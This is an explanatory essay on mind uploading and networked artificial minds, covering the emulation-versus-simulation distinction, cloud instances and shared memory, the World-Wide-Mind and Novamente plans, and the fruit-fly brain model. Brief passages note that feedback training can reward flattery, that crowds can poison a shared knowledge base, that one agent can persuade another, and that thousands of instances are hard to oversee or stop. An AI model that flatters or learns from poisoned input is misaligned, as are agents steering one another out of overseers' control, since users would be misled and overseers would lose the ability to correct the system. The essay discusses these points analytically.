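# Mind uploading and networked artificial minds in the cloud: feasibility and consequences for AI safety

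## What uploaded and networked minds are

Mind uploading is the proposal to copy a person's mind from the brain and run it as software. A broader proposal would run many uploaded minds, along with minds that engineers build from scratch, on networked computers, where they could learn from many people at once.

Mind uploading and networked artificial minds are quite different projects. In mind uploading, researchers scan a particular brain and build a working model of it. Networked artificial minds are agents, or programs that pursue goals by taking actions, placed on a network where many users can correct them, rate them and give them new material. Yampolskiy (2014) treated the two as one subject in *The Universe of Minds*. He argued that if materialism is true, accurate software copies of human minds are possible and belong to the same class of programs as any agent an engineer designs.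 This is a reasonable claim about what could exist but a poor guide to the evidence, because nobody has come close to uploading a person (the work has reached roughly the fruit fly), while companies already run networked agents for paying customers.

### Uploads and simulations

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic procedure as scanning one brain's structure in detail and constructing a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom define "faithful" using a distinction from computer science. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what causes them, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

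They also gave a stricter version in symbols. A system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next under a rule f, given an input I. A second rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of that system has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. For example, a quartz clock on a shelf simulates a pendulum clock because it shows the same time, but it doesn't emulate it because its mechanism is different. If both clocks are tipped on their sides, the pendulum clock stops and the quartz clock keeps running.

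An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, not only its outward behaviour.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model, a program that learns from text to predict what text comes next, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the same physical trace that the brain had laid down, or would report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

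Some products also use the language of mind uploading. A phone app called Mind Upload, for example, invites people to "upload your consciousness" by submitting thoughts and memories. By the definition above, the result is a simulation, however well it converses.

Telling the two apart from outside is harder than the diary example suggests. Yampolskiy proposed a test for copied minds in which the original person questions the copy, by text only, about things only the original would know, such as passwords and recent dreams. The diary model would fail at once. But the test is based only on outputs, so a model with a much richer record, such as years of messages or recordings, could pass for a long time using material it had merely stored.

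The definition needs a qualification about the "chosen level of detail". Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a scale below which detail stops mattering, much as a programmer can ignore the individual electric currents in a chip. They wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists. Most respondents to an informal poll at their 2007 workshop favoured a level somewhere in the wide range between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside the cells.

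An upload need not do exactly what the person would have done. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and even an excellent model would drift from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a less strict standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the upload does is something the person might have done. They also distinguished emulating a brain typical of the species from emulating an individual, which requires keeping most of that individual's memories and skills. They listed being conscious and being the same person as further levels of success, but set those questions aside.

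Zanichelli and colleagues define the terms even more strictly. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the target brain's neurons, and they rate models on criteria including the accuracy of their wiring, the variety of their cell types and their plasticity (whether their connections change with experience). A model that meets their minimum counts as an emulation, though it may still be a poor one.

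### One request, thousands of instances

The terms used for networked minds come from ordinary computing. A process is a program that a computer has loaded into memory and is running, and the same program can run as many processes at once. The program behind a chatbot is a neural network, which stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. An instance is one running copy of a model or, if anyone ever makes one, of an upload. Instances of large models run in data centres, buildings full of computers with the power and cooling to keep them going. A cloud provider rents out computing in its data centres, and "the cloud" is essentially those buildings and the network that connects customers to them.

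Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle. His phone sends the question to a data centre, where a load balancer (a program that spreads traffic over many machines) forwards it to one of many groups of computers, each holding a full copy of the same weights. The model instance running there turns the question into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Thousands of other instances are answering other people at the same time, and none of them receives anything from his conversation. If he asks a follow-up question, it may well go to a different machine, which can continue only because the service supplies the conversation so far. Answering him does not change the weights, so the system learns nothing from the exchange.

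Users seldom notice the routing unless it goes wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why its Claude models gave some poor answers in August 2025. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. A change in load balancing on 29 August then misrouted more traffic, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16 percent, according to InfoQ (2025). Many users had trouble while others saw nothing unusual, which made the reports hard to reconcile. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and two further bugs arose on the Google hardware. The company attributed all the problems to infrastructure. Instances with identical weights can evidently behave differently for reasons that can't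 be found by inspecting the weights alone.

The philosopher David Chalmers has considered several candidates for what a user is talking to when they talk to a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists them as the model itself, the hardware that serves it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and the thread of a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation thread, while Congdon thinks there is little to gain from searching for a location. Whoever is right, the essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out that no single hardware instance contains all the information about a conversation. For learning, the philosophical answer matters less than where information persists, because information kept in one thread helps only one user, while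 a change to the weights reaches every user.

Two instances of one upload would drift apart more than two chatbot instances with fixed weights, because a brain changes its connections as it learns and a faithful copy would too. The uploads would begin to diverge as soon as they had different experiences, but a minute after copying they would still share every memory except the last minute's. Yampolskiy therefore goes too far in concluding that minds cannot be cloned at all because the copies would be as different as twins.

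### Three ways to learn from many users

If conversations leave the weights alone, a networked system needs some other arrangement before its users can teach it anything.

The least drastic form is a shared store, a memory that many instances read and write while their weights stay fixed. For example, each employee in an office might have a separate instance of the same assistant. One instance works out, after a couple of failures, how to file an expense claim on the company website, and records the steps. A week later, a colleague's instance looks them up. Only the text in a database has changed, so an administrator can remove the lesson from the store by deleting the entry.

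In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, ShareMem, to address the problem of what to leave out of the common pool. For example, one employee's preferred way of naming files may not suit everyone in the office, even though a procedure for writing code might. A language model first edits a single user's list of experiences, with instructions to replace specific values with general placeholders. Accepted edits then go to a second step, which decides whether to change the common pool. For a new task, the agent gets at most five entries from the private and common lists combined, and it looks up personal preferences only in its own user's records.

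ShareMem's gains were small. On a test of website navigation, it raised the rate of correct steps for four language models by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over agents that had only their own user's experience. The test removed anything about the website in question from each user's history, so other users' experience should have helped most there. On a second test, of personal errands such as deliveries and travel, average success rose by 1.25 to 2.46 points. The user's own preferences made a much larger difference. One of the models, Qwen 3.6-27B, succeeded about 7 percent of the time with no long-term memory, 27 percent with the user's own preferences, and 29 percent with sharing added. When Hu and colleagues also let the agents see other users' preferences, average success was lower than with ShareMem for all four models.

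In weight sharing, each instance changes its own weights, and the system combines the changes so that every instance receives what the others learned. Phone keyboards can work this way. Each phone adjusts a small word-prediction model to its owner's typing and sends the adjustments, but not the messages, to the maker's server. The server averages them with those from other phones and sends back an improved model. If enough people type a slang word, it will then appear as a suggestion on phones whose owners have never used it.

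A large set of numbers has changed in every copy, and there is no separate entry for the slang word that anyone could find and delete. The averaging works only because all the copies began with the same layout, so a given number plays the same part in each. Two human brains do not share a layout in this way, and Yampolskiy left open whether two uploads could merge into a single mind.

Finally, in feedback training, the developer adjusts a model's weights based on users' reactions, such as when a person presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer or a programmer accepts a suggested line of code. The developer collects many of these reactions, trains the model to produce more of what people approved, and gives every instance the new weights. A reaction carries much less information than the procedure the office assistant contributed, and what the user liked may have been flattery.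 *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small language model learns from user feedback on the job and when it decays.

An agent can learn from feedback without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that the feedback agents with frozen weights generate in ordinary work is enough for them to learn from. So anyone asking a company whether its product "learns from users" also needs to ask what the learning changes, and whether anyone can read the result or undo it.

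### Building, learning and oversight

The cases raise three questions: whether such a system can be built, how much it could learn, and who could oversee it. Whether uploads can be built is still far from settled, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to working directly on brain emulation. The question is largely settled for networked agents because products already exist, and the debate is now about how much they can learn from a crowd of users.

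Both are hard to oversee. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that engineers could run an emulation from a database of low-level facts about the brain and rules for how its parts affect one another, with little understanding of how the whole produces intelligence. Developers of large neural networks are already in a similar position, because they can inspect every weight but may still be unable to say what a given one does. A shared store is easier to inspect because it is text, though someone has to read it. Stopping a system that runs as thousands of instances, in buildings that may belong to several companies, requires knowing where all the instances are.

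## Two early plans: the World-Wide-Mind and the virtual parrots

Two plans from the 2000s described in some detail how a mind might run on the internet and learn from the people there. The World-Wide-Mind would have joined programs by many authors into a single mind. A small company called Novamente wanted to fill virtual worlds with talking parrots and let crowds of players teach them. Neither plan involved copying a brain, and both led to working software, though far less than their inventors had hoped.

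### A mind assembled from servers

In *Distributing a Mind on the Internet*, the Dublin computer scientist Mark Humphrys (2001) argued that building a mind may be too big a job for any single laboratory. The usual remedy was to split the work, with one group taking vision and another language, but Humphrys thought researchers would never agree on how to split it, or even on what the pieces were. He proposed that they build whatever they liked, accept that the results would overlap and conflict, and add software to settle the conflicts.

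Humphrys also complained that researchers rarely used each other's programs because installing them was so much trouble. The Web had avoided that problem by leaving each document on its author's machine for anyone to visit, and he wanted to do the same with artificial minds. He knew how quickly such programs vanished. He had put a simple chatbot online in 1989, and many people talked to it, but by 1990 it was no longer running.

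The plan had three main kinds of server (a program on a networked machine that answers requests). A world server holds an environment with a body in it. It reports what the body senses and carries out the body's actions. A mind server receives that report and returns an action. An action selection server collects suggested actions from several mind servers and returns one of them. From outside, it looks like any other mind server, so it can be part of a larger system. Users with no technical skill could pick some minds, a selection server and a world, run the combination, and publish it if it worked.

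Other researchers had blamed slow progress in AI on too little speed, too few artificial neurons or too little data. In *Constructing complex minds through multiple authors*, Humphrys and O'Leary (2002) added "not enough authors" to the list. They compared a high-level mind to London, which no single company built. But they had no evidence that adding authors would make a mind more capable, and they accepted that theoretical breakthroughs would also be needed.

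### One action, step by step

Suppose a simulated animal lives on a grid with food and a predator. A user starts a client, the program that drives the whole run, and gives it the addresses of a world server and a selection server. The selection server gets the addresses of two mind servers by different authors, which can be called Food and Safety. One action then goes through the network as follows:

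1. The client asks the world server for the current state, x. The reply shows food to the east and a predator just beyond it.
2. The client sends x to the selection server, which passes it to Food and Safety.
3. Food suggests going east and Safety suggests going west. Each also supplies numbers showing how much the choice matters to its goal.
4. The selection server settles on one action, a, and returns it to the client.
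5. The client sends a to the world server, which moves the animal and returns the new state, y.
6. The client reports y to the selection server, so that any component that learns can work out whether the action paid off. Then the cycle starts again.

The two minds exchange numbers because they have little else in common. Their authors may have used different languages and methods, and neither program contains any account of the other's goal. Humphrys defined two quantities. The Q-value, Qᵢ(x,a), is how good action a is in state x for the goal of mind i. The W-value is how bad it is for that mind to lose. If aᵢ is the action it prefers and a is the action the animal takes, the loss is

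Qᵢ(x,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x,a).

With some made-up values, the choice might look like this:

| Action | Value to Food | Value to Safety | Loss to Food | Loss to Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| North | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| West | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Humphrys and O'Leary listed four rules for picking the winner. "Maximize the Best Happiness" picks the action with the highest single value in the table, which sends the animal east. "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness" picks the action whose largest loss is smallest, which is north. The other two rules minimise the total loss or maximise the total value, and they also give north. These two rules always agree because each mind's best value stays the same whichever action wins. North was neither mind's first choice. The selection server can find such a compromise only by asking each mind about actions that mind didn't suggest, which takes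 more messages.

Suppose the user adds an exact copy of Food on another machine. The total value of going east rises to 20, against 18 for north, so the rules based on totals send the animal towards the predator. The rule that minimises the worst loss still sends it north. Humphrys and O'Leary recommended filling a mind with near-duplicates so that when one server was down a similar one would answer in time, but under some of their own rules each one would also have counted as an extra vote.

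The numbers are also hard to check. In a longer technical report, Humphrys described the minds as hidden programs on remote servers, with no requirement to disclose how they work. An author could therefore exaggerate a program's values, and a user might notice only from how the animal behaved.

### What became of the World-Wide-Mind

By 2002 the project had several grid worlds and minds online, written by different authors in two programming languages and hosted on separate servers. Each author's mind could explore the other's world, which showed that remote reuse worked, at least for simple cases. The whole plan depended on choosing among remote minds by different authors, as in the example above, but that was still future work.

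Humphrys guessed in his technical report that in perhaps 99 percent of the pairings a user could choose, the mind would be unable to make sense of the world. He relied on users to find the rest by trial and error. Delay was another difficulty. A virtual world can freeze while messages cross the network, but a robot or a multiplayer game often can't. The plan was supposed to make local installation unnecessary, but for robots, Humphrys and O'Leary suggested experimenting online and then trying to install the chosen minds locally.

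It did not worry them that nobody would understand the finished mind as a whole, since someone would understand each piece. That may be enough for building the mind, but it is less adequate for correcting it. If the animal walks into the predator, the fault could lie in Food, in Safety, in the selection rule or in the user's decision to combine them, and a different person may be responsible for each.

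Humphrys's *World-Wide-Mind publications* dates the realisation of the "dream" to 12 February 2018, when the website Ancient Brain opened. People can write and upload code for worlds there, and according to Humphrys's *World-Wide-Mind development*, the site uses JavaScript graphics that run on the visitor's own computer. Calling this the realisation of the dream is generous. The site makes it easy to try other people's programs, which was half the aim, but the 2002 paper had argued for running programs on remote servers rather than on the user's computer, so that a single mind could have parts scattered across the world.

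### Millions of parrots

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who founded Novamente, wanted many people to teach his AI, rather than many people to write it as Humphrys had proposed. His company was building one design, a large program meant to grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can learn and pursue goals across many fields. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) estimated that the software was about 40 percent complete and said three people were working on it full time. They were teaching it through a humanoid figure in a simulated room, where a human teacher controlled another figure. The lessons were at the level of playing fetch and remembering that a hidden object still exists.

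A simulated room has only as many teachers as the company can pay, but online virtual worlds such as Second Life already had millions of registered users, each with an avatar (a figure the user controls). In September 2007 Novamente announced a partnership with the Electric Sheep Company to put its software into such worlds. Ward, the BBC's technology correspondent, reported that pets would come first, then talking parrots and babies.

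Goertzel valued the parrots mainly because they would learn language. He imagined millions of them in many virtual worlds, chatting with whoever they met. Each would have its own memories and habits, but all would share one knowledge base, which included their English. Every conversation could improve it. In today's terms, this is a shared store that improves through user feedback.

The parrots' thinking would also have been spread over many computers. In an interview for UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), Goertzel estimated that about a quarter of the processing had to stay on a central server farm, "just for computer science reasons", while the rest could run on users' machines. He had in mind Croquet, a virtual world that ran on its users' computers without central servers. If the agents' brains worked the same way, he said, the result would be "a genuine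 Global Brain". He gave no measurements to support these fractions, and they depended on how often the two parts would have to exchange data, which usually limits a mind spread over distant machines.

In an earlier essay, Goertzel had announced that a "global Web mind" was coming soon and could be built with existing technology. Humphrys dismissed talk of an intelligent network as a vague analogy with the brain, and held that a network mind would need AI programs communicating with each other, not just pages and links. Goertzel later moved closer to that view. An abstract in IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013) suggests that an AGI studying the internet could act as the "central conscious theater" of a distributed global brain, and perhaps eventually as a "global AI nanny" that helps society monitor its own behaviour.

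Uploads came into the plan only in passing, at the end of the 2007 talk. Goertzel imagined partial human uploads, baby AIs and human-controlled avatars living together in a world like Second Life, which he thought would be a great way for AIs to learn. He didn't explain what a partial upload would be, and the parrot plan doesn't depend on one.

### Why crowds were supposed to be good teachers

Goertzel argued for the parrots in *On the Merits of Parrots*, a post on Novamente's blog that presented the "wisdom of crowds" as a strategy for educating young AIs. His argument rests on four claims, some stronger than others.

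The basic claim is that a crowd can teach a machine well. Goertzel told UgoTrade that anyone who releases virtual babies or pets gets a huge number of people to teach them at low cost. Players would pass on human knowledge just by playing with the animals. He seems right about the number of teachers, but only if the animals are entertaining enough for people to keep coming back, and in 2007 nobody had shown that they would be.

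Goertzel's plan also depended on users rewarding correct language. A parrot that answers sensibly should get more praise and attention than one that babbles, so a program that seeks praise should gradually learn good English. This is plausible for grammar and basic relevance, because people find nonsense tiresome. But as with feedback training today, users may instead be praising a joke or flattery.

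Some users would teach the parrots rubbish for fun. Goertzel argued that this would do no lasting harm to what the parrots learned, because even a prankster prefers a parrot that speaks well. Someone who wants a parrot to insult the neighbours, for example, will enjoy a fluent insult more than a garbled one and reward it more. This is a good point about fluency, but it doesn't address what the parrot says, since the same reward strengthens both the grammar and the insult. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a public test of the claim in 2016.

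Finally, the parrots were supposed to share what they learned without becoming identical. English would go into the common base, while each parrot kept its own memories and tastes. This part of the design remains sound, and ShareMem has the same two layers. But somebody has to decide which lessons belong in which layer. For the parrots, this sorting would also have been a safety measure, because an insult learned by one parrot would bother only one household unless it entered the common base, where it would reach millions.

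### The dogs that learned to sit

Novamente got as far as virtual dogs. New Scientist described a demonstration in March 2008, in an article that a robotics blog reposted as *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010). A man tells a virtual dog to sit, and it does nothing. He repeats the command, and it lies down. Then he makes his own avatar sit and tells the dog to try, and the dog sits.

The teacher had to type a message to tell the dog's program that a lesson was starting. The program then recorded what the avatar did, tried variations and kept those that earned a "good dog". This was much easier in the virtual world than it would have been for a robot. A robot has to recognise its teacher's legs through a camera, from any angle, whereas the dog's program received the exact coordinates of every object. Goertzel said his dogs had learned to play fetch, dance a few steps, and kick and dribble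 a football.

The pets could also learn without a teacher. They were programmed with drives such as hunger and thirst, and the software searched its record of past events for actions that tended to come before food. A dog might learn to touch its bowl when a person walked into the room. Goertzel called this a rudimentary form of gestural communication and hoped that language could grow out of it, as he believed it does in children. Sitting and touching a bowl are much simpler than speech, though. Sitting is also easier to reward accurately than conversation, because anyone can see at once whether a dog has sat down.

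Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the philosophy but worried that people would get tired of training their pets. He also asked what results showed that Goertzel's team was making progress compared with others who had tried similar things. According to the article, pooling the pets' knowledge would address the boredom, because once one pet had mastered a trick, Novamente's servers would make it easier for the rest to learn. That may well have helped, but it didn't answer Roy's question about results. The demonstration showed a handful of tricks, and neither the crowd nor the parrots existed yet.

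Digital Trends reported that the company expected the pets to debut in 2008, and New Scientist also reported that they were due "later this year". It is unclear whether they ever went on general sale. Goertzel's résumé, *Goertzel CV May 2021*, lists his work on the virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company among more than twenty consulting contracts. It also records the launch of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In the earlier UgoTrade interview, he was still debating the project and was unsure whether openness would make AGI safer, because it would give the code both to people with bad intentions and to more people who could help secure it.

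He predicted faster progress than he achieved. In March 2001, writing about his previous company's system, Webmind, Goertzel (2001) expected a program that could hold highly intelligent English conversations within one to three years. In the 2007 talk, he suggested that powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020 with a concerted funding effort, and that Novamente might get there in five years if it had enough money and everything went right. He thought emulating the human brain would take until about 2040, because nobody understood its higher functions.

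Goertzel also predicted a "positive Singularity", a beneficial transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people. In a 2006 talk he said it was ten years away "if we really, really try", and The New Atlantis (2009) reported him saying at a conference three years later that seven years were left. Both statements point to 2016. His forecasts are hard to score strictly because they came with conditions about money and effort. Still, every date except 2040 has passed without the predicted event, and none of his own systems came close.

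### What today's systems kept and dropped

Later commercial systems share more with these plans than the plans' modest results would suggest. People use a chatbot through a remote service without installing it, as Humphrys wanted them to use minds. Like the parrots, the instances of a chatbot share a great deal, including their English, and many products add separate memories for each user. Developers also collect users' reactions and train on them, as Goertzel intended.

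The companies that built language models dropped the virtual bodies and the idea that a machine should learn to speak by talking to people. A language model learns English from an enormous collection of text before it is released to customers. Humphrys and O'Leary may have been right that AI had too few authors. Millions of people have now contributed, mostly without knowing it, but they wrote text rather than mind servers, and a handful of companies built the models. Most of the processing also went to data centres, though phone keyboards come closer to Goertzel's figure of three quarters on users' machines.

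Numeric bidding has largely gone as well. Humphrys and O'Leary chose numbers because nearly all earlier attempts to design a language for programs to negotiate in had failed. Agents built on language models can write to each other in English, so they can explain a plan or ask for help, even when different companies made them. They can also persuade each other to do things. With its bid of 8, Safety could only win or lose the choice of one step on the grid, but a sentence from one agent can change what another does for the rest of the task.

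## The fruit fly brain in a virtual body, and the distance to a human upload

Goertzel expected that emulating a human brain would take until about 2040. The largest brain that researchers have fully mapped so far is that of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which has about 140,000 neurons (nerve cells) in 0.04 cubic millimetres. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this brain to a simulated body, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His claim goes well beyond the evidence, although the brain model is serious science and has been tested in experiments.

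### Mapping, recording and modelling a fly

To emulate a brain, researchers need to map its wiring, record its activity and build a model that fits both. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers using a single animal would have to record its activity first. Zanichelli and colleagues found that data on both wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Models of the fly usually take their wiring from one insect and their other parameters from experiments on many more.

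A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them. The FlyWire project made the first connectome of an entire adult fly brain, using a female's brain that a laboratory had stained with heavy metals, sliced very thinly and photographed with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work; FlyWire cut the time for corrections to about 19 minutes per neuron. The finished map, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another.

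Recording brain activity is further behind. Researchers usually breed flies whose neurons glow when active, then film the brain through a microscope. But the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen throughout a fly's brain scatter the light, and the neurons are small and tightly packed. One team surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each point in its images was 10 micrometres deep, while a typical neuron's cell body is 2 to 6 micrometres across. Some of the fly's sensory neurons can also fire more than 200 times a second, too fast for such a film to capture each signal. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had recorded over 90 percent of the neurons at once with each cell distinguishable.

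This weakens the third step, because modellers need good recordings to adjust the unknown properties of the neurons until the model's activity matches the animal's. Otherwise, they have to borrow values from other experiments or guess.

### A model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, borrowed nearly everything and fitted a single number. Their model covers 127,400 neurons and treats them all as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which add up their inputs, gradually lose the total, and fire if it gets high enough. Two equations describe each neuron:

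dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20, dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it is receiving, both in millivolts, and time is in milliseconds. With no input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the signal changes g in every neuron downstream by

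w = ±0.275 × (number of synapses between the two).

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Suppose a neuron sends one signal through 100 excitatory synapses. The receiving neuron's g jumps by 27.5, but g fades quickly while the voltage is still climbing, so the voltage peaks only about 4.3 millivolts above rest. The neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest, so two such signals arriving together would be enough.

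The synapse counts come from the connectome, and the signs come from software that uses a neuron's appearance under the microscope to predict which chemical it releases. The constants come from earlier studies of flies, except for the strength of a single synapse, which is 0.275. Shiu and colleagues chose that value so that a motor neuron called MN9 reached about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate when the sugar-tasting neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

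In the model, strong activity in the sugar neurons spread to 455 neurons, including several that move the proboscis. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run on the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. The model's success therefore depended on the fly's own pattern of connections.

The most convincing result was an unexpected prediction. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons instead suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop it when the sugar signal was strong. The team bred flies whose Ir94e neurons it could switch on with light, and found both effects. The model also did well on a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. One group of touch neurons in that circuit has 78 synapses onto a key cell, but the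 model correctly predicted that the group would not activate that cell strongly.

The failures had recognisable causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably by inhibiting another neuron that normally suppresses the feeding pathway. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit and activating it has no effect. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that seems to act through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model omits.

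### What the 95 percent measures

Human Progress carried text saying that the brain model in Eon's fly "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", and Futurism repeated the number. This sounds as though the model could predict a fly's movements almost perfectly.

The 95 percent figure most likely comes from one experiment in the *Nature* paper. Shiu and colleagues activated each of 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region in the model and noted whether MN9 fired at all. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted a lift for 11 types, and 10 of them produced one. It predicted no lift for the other 95, but 4 of them produced one. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, though the paper's text gives only "greater than 90%".

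Most types produced no lift, so high scores were easy to get. Answering "no lift" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 percent. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did produce a lift, with only one false alarm.

The model was right on 91 percent of the 164 predictions that the team could check, or 84 percent excluding this experiment. Both are good results for a model with one fitted number. But the predictions were about questions such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding, and none tested how closely a simulated fly's movements match a real fly's.

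### What Eon Systems added

Shiu now works at Eon, where he and four colleagues gave the model a body. In their video, a virtual fly walks across sand towards pieces of banana, stops to clean itself when imaginary dust collects on it, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how this works. The dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and if the right output neurons fire, a separate program moves the forelegs over the antennae. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

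| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections within the brain | The FlyWire connectome |
| Activity of the visual neurons | A second model, with mapped wiring and trained settings |
| How strongly taste or dust excites the brain | Chosen by hand |
| Which output neurons control the body | A few picked from earlier experiments |
| How far those neurons turn or speed up the body | Chosen by hand |
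| Leg movements in walking | Programs trained to imitate real flies |
| Body and joints | An existing model based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord | Left out |

The announcement described the brain as having over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called it "a copy of a biological brain" that was making a body move. At first, outsiders could check only part of this. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had put the code for its brain model online, which was based on the 2024 paper, but had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Eon's explanation, which followed on 10 March, describes the design frankly but gives no measurements comparing the virtual fly's behaviour with that of real flies.

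Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the virtual body produces most of the behavior that impresses viewers. The brain model gives something like a "go forward" command, and an existing walking program moves the six legs. A short script could replace the brain model by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same.

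This is a strong objection to the video as evidence, but the connectome's wiring does help determine when the fly eats. Eon uses the neuron MN9 to trigger feeding, and in the shuffling test, scrambled wiring almost never passed the sugar signal on to MN9. However, the decision to eat is so simple that a viewer can't tell whether a brain or three lines of code made it.

Eon concedes much of the criticism. In its post, it calls the visual activity, prominent in the video, "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour, and warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover an animal's full behaviour. It argues that a few output neurons may be enough to predict much of what a fly will do, just as an observer can predict much of what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. Real flies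 do have neurons that trigger turning or grooming, but more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the body, many of them acting in groups, and Eon uses only a handful. The company presents the fly as a first step and a way to test methods of connecting brains to bodies, which seems fair.

Andregg defended the word "upload" by telling The Verge that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard the 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model that uses some anatomical wiring.

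Levels are still a sensible idea, and Zanichelli and four colleagues, including Shiu, use them too. On their scales, the fly model does well for wiring, and its 127,400 neurons are about 91 percent of those in the finished map, just over their threshold for a whole brain. But its connections never change, and it includes none of the chemicals that alter how neurons respond, so it sits at the "pure simulation" end of those two scales. It is also not a copy of any particular fly, because the wiring came from one fly, the body from a scan of another, and the walk from recordings of still others.

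### The male fly and the video games

A newer connectome covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord that Eon had to do without. It contains about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the cord. The Janelia research campus in Virginia produced it with help from Google, and Zanichelli and colleagues listed it as complete in 2025. The cord carries commands to the muscles and sensations back to the brain, so a modeller could in principle move the legs with the fly's own circuits instead of a trained program.

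In September 2026, the release set off a wave of amateur projects. People posted videos of the fly's brain apparently playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom, moving around in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Someone also had it trade cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations and concluded that most of the ones whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

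The Beat Saber project's creator said its model had been trained too heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, or used training to change its connections. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point". Enough training can make almost any large network play a game, so success is weak evidence about the fly.

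He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. He gives good reasons for the first claim. A connectome can be written as a large table of the number of synapses from each neuron to every other, and a simulation needs much more than these counts. The second claim is harder to establish because no accepted test for consciousness exists, but nothing in the demonstrations suggests that he is wrong. He says that getting a complete loop to work in an unaltered connectome is still a research problem.

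### From a fly to a mouse

Eon told reporters that it planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Wissner-Gross wrote that after the fly, the mouse was a question "of scale, not of kind". Scale alone is a hard problem, though. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole, and current projects are aiming for ten cubic millimetres.

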